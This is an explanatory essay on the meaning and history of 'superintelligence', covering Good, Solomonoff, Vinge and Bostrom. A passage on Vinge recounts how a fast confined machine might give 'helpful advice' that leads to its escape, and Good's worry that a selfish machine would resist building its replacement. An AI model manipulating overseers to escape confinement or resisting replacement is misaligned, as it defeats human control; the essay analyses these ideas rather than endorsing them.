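# Superintelligence: what the word means, what is promised of it, and how it differs from general AI

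## What superintelligence means, and the terms needed to discuss it

A superintelligence is a mind, usually imagined as a machine, that far surpasses people at nearly everything minds do. It is still hypothetical, although several companies say they aim to build it. Many machines already far surpass people at particular tasks, such as playing chess, but they are not superintelligent because their lead covers too few tasks.

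Stockfish is a free chess program maintained by volunteers. One rating list puts it at about 3650 on the Elo scale, which uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict the score between them. The highest rating any human has reached is 2882, set by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The comparison is rough because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents, but at face value the 768-point gap means that Stockfish would score about 99 points in 100 games against Carlsen at his peak. The gap was already plain in August 2014, when the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against an earlier version with a handicap in his favour. Nakamura had the help of another chess program in two games, and Stockfish started a pawn down in the other two. Stockfish won one game and drew one under each arrangement.

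Stockfish is superhuman at chess, but it cannot translate a sentence, read an X-ray or plan a holiday, and a faster computer would only make it better at chess. In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) call such programs "domain-specific" superintelligences. Their examples are Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which mastered Go and shogi as well as chess. Most writers reserve "superintelligence", without a qualifier, for something with far more range.

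### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Computer scientists call a system like Stockfish narrow AI, meaning that it performs well at one task or a small family of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would perform far above the human level across the same range of tasks.

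*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives short definitions of the main terms. It defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals" and narrow intelligence as that ability in a narrow domain, such as chess. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond the human level. Other authors use definitions that are not equivalent, as the glossary warns.

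Sources classify today's chatbots differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts them as "general-purpose AI", a term for systems that people can put to many different uses, and cautions readers not to confuse it with AGI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) instead groups ChatGPT with the voice assistants Siri and Alexa as narrow AI, supposedly the view of most experts. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also classes most such models as narrow, but based on how much human adjustment a system needs for each use. By that measure, a system needing a hundred interventions is narrower than one needing ten. This is worth measuring, but it is closer to independence than to range. Judged by range, grouping ChatGPT with Siri looks badly out of date. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists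 among the results of recent AI runs a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

Many people don't call such systems AGI because their abilities are uneven. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* recounts that when researchers scored models like ChatGPT on ten areas of cognition, the models did very well at mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, but poorly at speed and at storing long-term memories. A system like this becomes an AGI when it matches people in its weak areas, and by then it has long since surpassed them in its strong ones. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. It would still fall short of a superintelligence, which has to be far better than people at almost everything.

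### Better at what, by how much, and than whom

A definition of superintelligence has to specify which people a machine must outperform, at which tasks, and by how much.

Breadth of tasks is usually called generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces a definition that separates it from capability. Under that definition, generality is the spread of tasks a system can solve, and capability is how far it gets, on average, as tasks become harder. Stockfish has enormous capability and almost no generality. Definitions of superintelligence all require a great deal of both, but small differences in wording change how much. The Singapore glossary requires superiority at "any" cognitive work, while Genewein and colleagues require it in "virtually all" tasks and domains. A machine that surpassed everyone at everything except writing jokes would meet the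 second definition but not the first. Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a looser wording when they polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 for what became *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in "most professions", so a machine could fail at many jobs and still qualify.

The size of the lead is the vaguest part of nearly every definition. Chess has a rating scale, so it is possible to say how far ahead Stockfish is and what follows from that. Wisdom, scientific taste and running a company have no such scale, so writers fall back on "far", "much" and "greatly". Genewein and colleagues picture intelligence as a continuum and don't mark an exact cut-off, because they consider AGI and ASI far enough apart for their purposes. They also say that measuring general ability above the human level with any finite set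 of tests is an unsolved problem.

A comparison class is the group of people a machine is compared with, and the choice of class can change whether the machine counts as superintelligent. Suppose someone builds a system exactly as good as the best specialist in each field. It diagnoses as well as the best physician and drafts contracts as well as the best lawyer, but no better.

| Comparison class | How the machine does | Verdict |
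|---|---|---|
| The median adult | Far ahead in almost every field | A superintelligence |
| The best expert in each field | Level | Not a superintelligence |
| A large organisation of experts | Behind on problems too big for one expert | Well short of a superintelligence |

Every row describes the same machine. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar machine and place it between AGI, which they define by comparison with the median person, and ASI, which they define by comparison with large groups of experts. They grant that it would arguably be a superintelligence of a sort. No one is both the best physician and the best lawyer, so a machine that only ties with the best human in each subject would still outperform any single person at most of what that person could attempt.

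Writers have used all of these standards. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compares the machine with the best human brains. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) compares it with the collective expertise of humanity. Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete standard. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010. This cut-off keeps the standard fixed, since people become more capable as their tools improve. Without it, the experts could in principle match any superintelligence by building one of their own and giving it the problem.

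Some researchers would rather not use human performance as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that comparison with people limits tests to the tasks people happen to do, and that the better measure is how quickly a system adapts to a new task. It also notes that machines that learn by playing against themselves can pass human performance without imitating it. The objection is persuasive as advice about testing, but the proposed definition still relies partly on comparison with people, because the paper's preferred goal is a system that can adapt to "exceed humans" at any task humans can do.

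### Consciousness, goals and economic impact

The term "superintelligence" describes what a mind can do, but people often read other claims into it. Three of these cause much of the confusion.

Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. *From chemistry to cognition*, a 2026 paper on the biological origins of consciousness, rejects the common assumption that a machine will become conscious once it is capable enough. It argues that cognition models the world and predicts what will happen next, while consciousness manages conflicts inside a system whose own survival is at stake, such as an animal's conflict between hunger and fear. On this account, a machine could keep getting better at modelling and predicting without ever becoming conscious. This is one theory among many. *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, another 2026 paper, grants that a machine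 might reproduce complex behaviour, and even hold a detailed model of itself, without feeling anything, but adds that the physical difference between brains and computers does not prove that consciousness needs biology. Whether a machine is conscious may matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but it has no bearing on whether the machine is superintelligent.

Another is that a superintelligence would have goals of its own. Stockfish is very good at achieving checkmate, a goal its programmers gave it. An AI agent, as the Singapore glossary uses the term, makes plans, carries out tasks with many steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI can have great ability without being an agent. They propose a "Scientist AI" that first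 generates theories about what causes what in the data it receives, then uses those theories to estimate the probability of each possible answer to a question. It has no lasting goals and does not act to push the world towards a preferred state.

The separation is harder to maintain in practice than in theory. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They constrain two of its ingredients, though they think constraining one would be enough, and examine how their system might still become an agent, either by accident or through deliberate modification. Some definitions also combine the two ideas. According to the Singapore glossary, its definition of AGI implies a high degree of autonomy, presumably because a worker who needs constant supervision cannot do most jobs.

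The last is economic impact. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, uses a more measurable definition, AI that replaces people in half or more of economically useful work, and explicitly lets narrow systems qualify. A thousand narrow programs that each took over one occupation could therefore transform society without any of them being superintelligent. Conversely, a superintelligence that its owners never used would transform nothing. Because nobody can be certain beforehand how much change a technology will bring, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines its levels of transformation by the technology's potential for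 practically irreversible change.

Some definitions of AGI also use money as a measure of ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, mentions definitions based on an economic result, such as $100 billion in profit. Such a figure is easy to check, but a popular product could reach it without being especially intelligent, and a competitor could keep a brilliant product from reaching it by giving away something similar.

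### Enhanced people, emulated brains and groups

The term "superintelligence" is not limited to computers. Bostrom's definition would include a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, if it were intelligent enough. It could also cover people whose abilities had been raised far beyond the normal range by drugs, genetic selection or brain implants. Erler and Müller mention Elon Musk's hope that links between brains and computers will eventually produce "superhuman intelligence", but observe that how this would happen is much less clear.

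An emulated brain is software that would reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. It might be no wiser than the original but still think faster, because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs about two billion cycles a second. Simulating a single firing would take many cycles, so the speed advantage would be smaller than the ratio of these two rates.

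It is disputed whether a group can be a superintelligence. A large company or the scientific community can do things that no individual can, so counting groups would mean that superintelligences have existed for centuries. Bostrom excluded them, arguing that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues do allow one artificial superintelligence to consist of millions of copies of a program working in parallel. This is closer to Bostrom's position than it looks, because such copies can share memories and coordinate in ways that a company's employees cannot.

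"Superintelligence" now nearly always means a machine. Biology limits how large a brain can grow and how fast it can run, so writers on the subject have mostly focused on machines, which are less limited in size and speed.

### Why the definition matters

If the definition of superintelligence is vague, forecasts, laws and promises about it will be vague too. In polls from 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would exist within thirty years of the first human-level machine. A question about machines outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts might well have drawn a lower number. A law needs an even more precise definition, because a company has to know whether the law applies before it trains a model. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, distinguishes regulatory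 purposes for a definition from technological and sociotechnical ones, and a phrase that is useful to philosophers can be useless to an inspector. Promises can be circular. If "superintelligence" means a machine that can do anything, then it can cure ageing and enclose a star in solar collectors by definition, and we learn nothing about medicine or space. Genewein and colleagues, whose standard is among the most demanding, warn that even a machine that met it would not be omnipotent and might be unable to do either.

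## 1965 to 1993: the ultraintelligent machine and greater-than-human minds

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave two BBC radio talks that raised the possibility of machines surpassing people. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", he said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than its makers. Even if people could keep it obedient by cutting its power at strategic moments, he said, they would feel humbled as a species, as they would if pigs or rats overtook them. Turing thought that if machines overtook people at all, they would almost certainly do so within a thousand years. In the other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads these remarks as satire aimed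 at intellectuals who feared for their own position, but thinks Turing sincerely believed that such machines were possible.

Turing did not give these machines a name or set a standard for them. The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good did both.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine has to beat the cleverest person at each activity, but not a large organisation. The paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and Good finished amending it in May 1964, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

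Good then argued, in a single sentence, that such a machine would soon lead to much better ones. The argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, so machine intelligence shoots upwards and leaves human intelligence far behind.

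Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion", and the name has stuck. His argument is sound up to the claim that the machine would be a better designer than people. Since people designed the machine, that claim also gives a reason to think it could improve on itself. The conclusion depends on the further step from one improvement to an explosion, and Good simply wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

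Machines that design better machines might not produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on an intelligence scale designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, which designs one that scores 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. An explosion requires that the gains stay large and that each new design not take much longer than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument for an explosion a stricter form in *The Singularity*, and that version also drew critics.

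Good had already thought about how the process might stall. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that there might be a ceiling on the intelligence of machines, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. If there were, he wrote, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women, who might find a way through it. He also worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. An editor of the volume added in a note at the end of the essay that some problems, such as psychical research, might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would make little headway for a very long time.

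The 1962 essay also describes how people might build the first such machine. Good thought the main problem was to give a machine the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the potential of a human baby to cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By 1965 Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a good guess about the design of today's leading AI systems. He declined to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

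### What Good hoped to gain

The 1965 paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good later called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote the sentence without this condition, as in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, which ends the quotation just before it. Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would have to trust its advice before they had any independent means of controlling it.

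Good's other writings from these years are more specific about the benefits. In 1962 he predicted that medicine and other pressing fields would make giant strides every month, and that human scientists might have to take a secondary role. He used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He thought the machines could also give useful political and economic advice, which they would need to do to make up for the trouble they caused. He expected the elimination of disease to bring overpopulation, and cheap robots to bring unemployment. He wanted there eventually to be only one machine, under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not fight. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into a single machine.

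Good (1959) had put it more starkly in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, saying that once machines took over all the problems of science and technology, nobody would need to work, and the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He therefore linked the promise to the danger from his earliest statement of the idea, because a machine that can solve problems that defeat everyone else is also one that nobody else can easily check or overrule.

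Good's predicted dates were wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI forecasts to their original sources, records that in 1959 Good predicted a really useful artificial brain in about twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century, and by 1970 he had settled on 1994, plus or minus ten years. These misses are evidence that Good misjudged how hard the first machine would be to build, but since nobody has built one, they are not evidence about what would happen afterward.

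### Solomonoff's model of accelerating progress

Good described an intelligence explosion without any mathematics, and Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had spent most of his career on the theory of how machines could learn from evidence, later supplied some. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) set out a series of milestones. One was a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for. The next was a machine about as capable as the entire computer science community, which Solomonoff put at several thousand creative people. The last was a machine many times as capable as that community.

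To estimate the time between the last two, he used a pair of equations:

- *dc/dt = Rx*. The computer science community, *c*, includes both people and machines and starts at a size of 1. It grows at a rate equal to spending on new machines, *R*, multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys, *x*.
- *d(ln x)/dt = Ac*. The computing power a dollar buys grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community.

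Solomonoff chose the constant *A* (about 0.173) so that, with a community fixed at size 1, the computing power a dollar buys would double every four years, his estimate of the rate at the time. Once machines have brought the community to size 2, the doubling time falls to two years. The added researchers make computers cheaper, which in turn allows more machines to join the community.

The doubling time here keeps shrinking, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it makes the community infinitely large on a definite date. If *R* is 1, meaning a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community, this happens after 4.62 years. It takes 11.11 years if *R* is 0.1 and 21.51 years if *R* is 0.01, so cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long.

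Most of the growth comes at the end. In the equations, with *R* at 0.1, a community takes more than five years to double and about another four and a half to reach ten times its original size. It then grows from ten times to a hundred times in roughly one year, and from there to infinity in about six weeks.

Solomonoff did not believe the infinity would occur. He noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and he singled out the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price falls had depended on a series of radically new technologies. He predicted instead a hundredfold growth in about eleven years, starting when ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, cost $100 million in total. He priced one such machine at $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand would have cost $100 billion, and prices had to fall a thousandfold.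 If prices halved every four years, that would take until about 2025.

Solomonoff's assumption about computing prices turned out to be cautious. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew about 1.5 times a year over six decades, doubling in less than two years. The model's second equation is weaker. It assumes that twice as many researchers will make progress twice as fast. Solomonoff gave no evidence for this, and it could easily fail if the extra researchers have to wait for the same factories and experiments. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement, but call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They point out that friction in finite systems usually slows growth long before it becomes infinite, so the curve flattens into an S. They add that nobody knows when this would happen to AI research.

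In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff suggested that the model might be too pessimistic. He reasoned that two scientists working separately produce about twice as much as one, but two who communicate very well produce far more, and the parts of a single large machine could share everything. He also thought his hardware price might be three to ten times too low, which would partly offset the first correction.

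Like Good, Solomonoff expected trouble along with the benefits. A scientific community a hundred times larger might produce in one year what had taken the previous hundred, including relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and the hydrogen bomb. Society had used nuclear energy poorly even with decades to think about it. He hoped intelligent machines would help people cope by explaining each new technology and predicting the results of social policies. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology that a machine could not make understandable.

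### Vinge's singularity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that anyone could see so far ahead. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA, predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen:

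- Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Only one of these routes aims to build an artificial mind from scratch. Vinge called the use of networks and interfaces to strengthen human minds "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably the easier path, because humans already come with the hardest problems solved. Among other projects, he suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. In 2014, Hikaru Nakamura failed to beat Stockfish even with another program's help, which is a small piece of evidence that such partnerships do not stay competitive forever.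 Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but he came to doubt it. Amplified people might form a sinister elite, and they would inherit the deadly competitiveness that evolution gave their ancestors, whereas a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", a point beyond which "our models must be discarded". He argued by analogy that animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the other animals, and people could no more predict what followed than a chimpanzee could forecast the stock market. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt the effect early, because their most careful extrapolations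 now reached the unknowable within decades instead of millions of years.

The claim is too strong, and Vinge did not keep to it. Later in the essay he predicted that superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows and that parts of a self could be copied and merged. It is more defensible to say that forecasts become unreliable where they depend on what a superhuman mind will choose or invent, while physics and arithmetic still apply. Solomonoff's hope that machines would forecast social change better than people do is compatible with this, because Vinge had in mind people trying to predict what happens after such machines arrive.

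Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. If single neurons computed far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1993 might be ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate increasingly complex chip design, and hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s. According to figures given by Genewein and colleagues, that leveling off did not occur. This removes one reason to expect that the Singularity would never come, but does not show that it will come.

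### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines, physically or by built-in rules, and using only results that people had examined. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would have enough time to devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He thought built-in rules would work no better, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

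The prisoner in this story has an ordinary human mind that runs very fast. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He plainly thought not. Running a dog's mind a million times faster would fit those thousand years into under nine hours, but a mind that cannot form the idea of a prime number would still be unable to form it. Vinge did allow that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different.

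The example shows that speed cannot make up for every limit on a mind. Speed could still add a lot to a human mind, because people can already do science, write down what they learn and build on it. A human mind at Vinge's speed would have a million years of thinking time in one calendar year, while twenty thousand experts working for ten years have two hundred thousand years between them. Weak superhumanity might therefore meet even the standard that Genewein and colleagues set, provided that one mind could master all the specialities and that the problem did not require slow experiments. Vinge thought that most speculation dealt only with the weak kind and that the strong kind was the better guide to the future, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

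Vinge too could picture a wonderful outcome, including lives that lasted as long as the universe, but he could also picture the physical extinction of humanity. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, which was that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

### How far, and at which activities

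Good, Solomonoff and Vinge left it unclear how much better than people a machine has to be. The word "far" in Good's definition rules out machines that are only a little cleverer than people, but he did not say where the cut-off lies. His argument does not need the word, since a machine slightly better than its human designers could still design an improved successor. Solomonoff did give a figure, a hundred times the size of the computer science community, but it measures the machines' research capacity. His own remark about two experts in one head implies that the same capacity can produce very different amounts of science. Existing tests could not settle the question either. Vinge guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

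"All" is also stricter than Good's argument requires. An explosion depends on skill at designing machines, which a machine could have without writing good poetry. In 1962 Good had described machines of limited intelligence that would translate languages and compose music at great speed, though mostly without inspiration by the standards of gifted people. He was almost certain that these machines would transform scientific research, yet they would not meet his 1965 definition. Vinge required greater-than-human intelligence but didn't list the activities it had to cover, and Solomonoff cared mainly about mathematics, science and industry. A machine that did a hundred times the work of the world's computer scientists but couldn't compose decent music would reach Solomonoff's last milestone without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

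## 1997 to 2014: Nick Bostrom's definition and its three forms

In December 1997 Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, drafted a paper setting out the case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among which he listed social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. This is close to Good's 1965 definition but allows a few exceptions, whereas Good required the machine to surpass humans at "all" intellectual activities.

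Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains two more definitions. He calls the one in chapter 2 tentative and the one in chapter 3 "still quite vague".

| Text | Whom it must beat | By how much | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, 1997–98 | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | Practically every field |
| Book, chapter 2 | Humans | "Greatly exceeds" | Virtually all domains of interest |
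| Book, chapter 3 | The best current human minds | "Greatly outperform" | Many very general cognitive domains |

The book also drops the requirement of wisdom, which Bostrom describes there as getting the important things approximately right. He imagines a huge, well-coordinated organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but fails to guard against catastrophe and collapses after a short period of explosive growth. He would still count it as a superintelligence if it were good enough at solving problems. Under the 1997 wording, it would qualify only if wisdom were one of the few fields in which a superintelligence didn't have to excel.

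### The 2014 wording, phrase by phrase

The definition in chapter 2 covers any "intellect" that "greatly exceeds" humans in cognitive performance across "virtually all domains of interest".

"Intellect" covers minds of any material or design, conscious or not, and Bostrom left open whether its thoughts are truly about anything. He set these questions aside because he wanted to study what might bring a superintelligence into existence and what would happen next. Among biological routes, he thought that selecting embryos over many laboratory generations could eventually produce at least a weak form of superintelligence. He was more doubtful about brain implants, because the eye can already send the brain nearly ten million bits a second and the slow part is making sense of them.

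It is harder to say what "intellect" rules out. In the revised version of his paper, Bostrom used the word to exclude companies and the scientific community. But in the book he defines each form of superintelligence as a kind of "system", and one form can consist of many separate minds.

"Greatly exceeds" is not quantified, and "humans" could mean average people or geniuses. In chapter 3 Bostrom chooses the best current minds as the comparison. In chapter 4 he adds two reference levels, both fixed at 2014 so that later human progress does not change them. One is a representative adult with the information and tools available in a rich country, and the other is the combined ability of all humanity. He calls a system vastly above the second level a "strong superintelligence". The label is confusing because Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, had used it for a mind that thinks better than people, not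 just faster, much like Vinge's strong superhumanity.

The phrase "virtually all domains" excludes chess programs, pocket calculators and bats, which interpret sonar better than people do. The word "virtually" allows small gaps. In a note, Bostrom says that a very fast system that could do everything except dance a mazurka should still count, because he cares about abilities with economic or strategic importance. This makes "of interest" a significant loophole, because the definition could then include a machine that ran companies and won wars but never wrote a decent poem.

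### Yudkowsky's scale and the problem of tic-tac-toe

The definition also needs the word "virtually" for a logical reason. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and two perfect players always draw, so a machine cannot greatly exceed people at it. If the definition required a large lead in every domain, no machine could satisfy it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, an online reference entry last updated in 2016, solves the problem with a scale for performance in a single domain:

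| Level | Performance in one domain |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most people |
| Par-human | About as good as most people, better in places and worse in others |
| Weakly superhuman | Usually better than everyone, and always better than most people |
| Strongly superhuman | Better than everyone by a significant margin |
| Optimal | As good as it is possible to be |

Yudkowsky's definition requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain, so a machine that draws at tic-tac-toe can still qualify. He allows a tie only where nobody could do better, whereas Bostrom's "virtually" allows exceptions without specifying them. The drawback of Yudkowsky's version is that it excludes a machine that is only weakly superhuman, and short of optimal, in even one domain. Optimal performance is also hard to verify outside simple games, since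 nobody knows what perfect play looks like in chess, let alone in diplomacy.

The levels do not always come in this order. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* points out that perfect tic-tac-toe is optimal without being superhuman. A program can also be strongly superhuman at a richer game and still sometimes make a move that human masters can see is wrong. Arbital discourages the phrase "human-equivalent" because it suggests a machine about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, which is an unlikely combination.

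### Speed superintelligence

The simplest of Bostrom's three forms is speed superintelligence, a system that has every ability of a human mind but works "much faster". By "much faster" he means several orders of magnitude faster.

In his earlier paper, Bostrom called this weak superintelligence and thought it would follow almost automatically from a human-level program, since a computer twice as fast would run the program twice as fast. If speeds doubled every 18 months, the program would run 10,000 times as fast in about 20 years and a million times as fast in about 30. By 2014 he noted that individual processors had stopped getting much faster and that supercomputers were gaining power mainly by using more of them. Extra processors speed up a single mind only if its work can be split among them, though he had expected brain simulations to split well.

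*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines an emulated brain running at 10,000 times human speed. He says it could finish a book within seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, a book that takes a person ten hours to read would take 3.6 seconds, and a thesis that takes four years at 2,000 hours a year would take 48 minutes, well under an afternoon. At a million times human speed, Bostrom says, the emulation could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours would feel like about 900 years without a break, which is close to his figure.

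The physical world would seem almost frozen to a mind like this. Bostrom's example is a friend dropping a teacup, which a mind at 10,000 times human speed could watch fall for several hours. He exaggerates, since a cup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes. A fall that felt like three hours would have to start nearly six metres up.

To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's, a one-second pause in conversation would feel like almost three hours. Bostrom therefore expected fast minds to spend their time with one another and to work mostly with digital objects, or with tiny robotic tools that can move faster than human limbs. Light travels about a million times faster than a jet, so at a million times human speed, sending a message to the other side of the world would feel about as long as flying there. Minds that had to talk often would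 do best to run on computers in the same building.

Experiments limit how much speed can achieve. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for cells to grow. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking takes about eight hours and the project takes a year and eight hours. At a million times, the thinking takes less than five minutes, but the project still takes a year. Thinking faster does not make the cells grow faster, though a fast thinker might find a way to learn the same thing from fewer or shorter experiments.

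Bostrom adds in a note that a human-like mind might go mad or get stuck in a rut after thousands of years of subjective time, even with holidays. If its memory had a fixed size, it would eventually have to forget something for each new thing it learned. The result also depends on which human mind the machine speeds up. A fast copy of an average novelist would produce many average novels, but it would still fall far short of outperforming the best human writers.

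### Collective superintelligence

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance "vastly outstrips" that of every cognitive system in existence today, over a wide range of very general domains. Bostrom treats companies, academic communities, countries and humankind as systems that solve intellectual problems, so a collective superintelligence has to outperform all of humanity as it was in the early twenty-first century. This is a far higher standard than the one his general definition sets for a single mind, which has to outperform individual people.

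Present-day companies fail this test. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* concludes that they are superintelligent only in a limited sense and come closest to collective superintelligence. Bostrom says modest improvements to society would not be enough either, such as a 50% rise in world population or a teaching method that let pupils finish six hours of school in four.

Bostrom's example of a society that would qualify is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with today's technology for communicating and coordinating but a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. New ideas would arrive very quickly, although no one there would be cleverer than the cleverest people on Earth. Bostrom admits that a real planet with that many people would collapse under its own gravity.

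By the same reasoning, humanity today may already be superintelligent compared with its Stone Age ancestors. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 11,700 years ago, and Bostrom says this growth alone could bring humanity close to superintelligence by the standards of that time. Language, and perhaps writing, cities and printing, might each have provided a large enough boost on its own. He thought the internet had not yet done so.

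There is a strong case that humanity qualifies as a superintelligence. Modern societies can predict eclipses centuries ahead and transplant kidneys, and no number of Stone Age bands could have done either with the knowledge they had. Most people alive today could not do either alone, so the superiority belongs to the group and its accumulated knowledge. If humanity qualifies, a superintelligence can arise without individual minds improving.

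Groups do best when a job divides into parts that people can work on at the same time and check separately. Bostrom's examples are building a space shuttle and running a hamburger chain. Coordination becomes harder as a group grows, because ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk and a hundred people form 4,950. Members also conceal information and compete for status. Some work hardly divides at all. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone.

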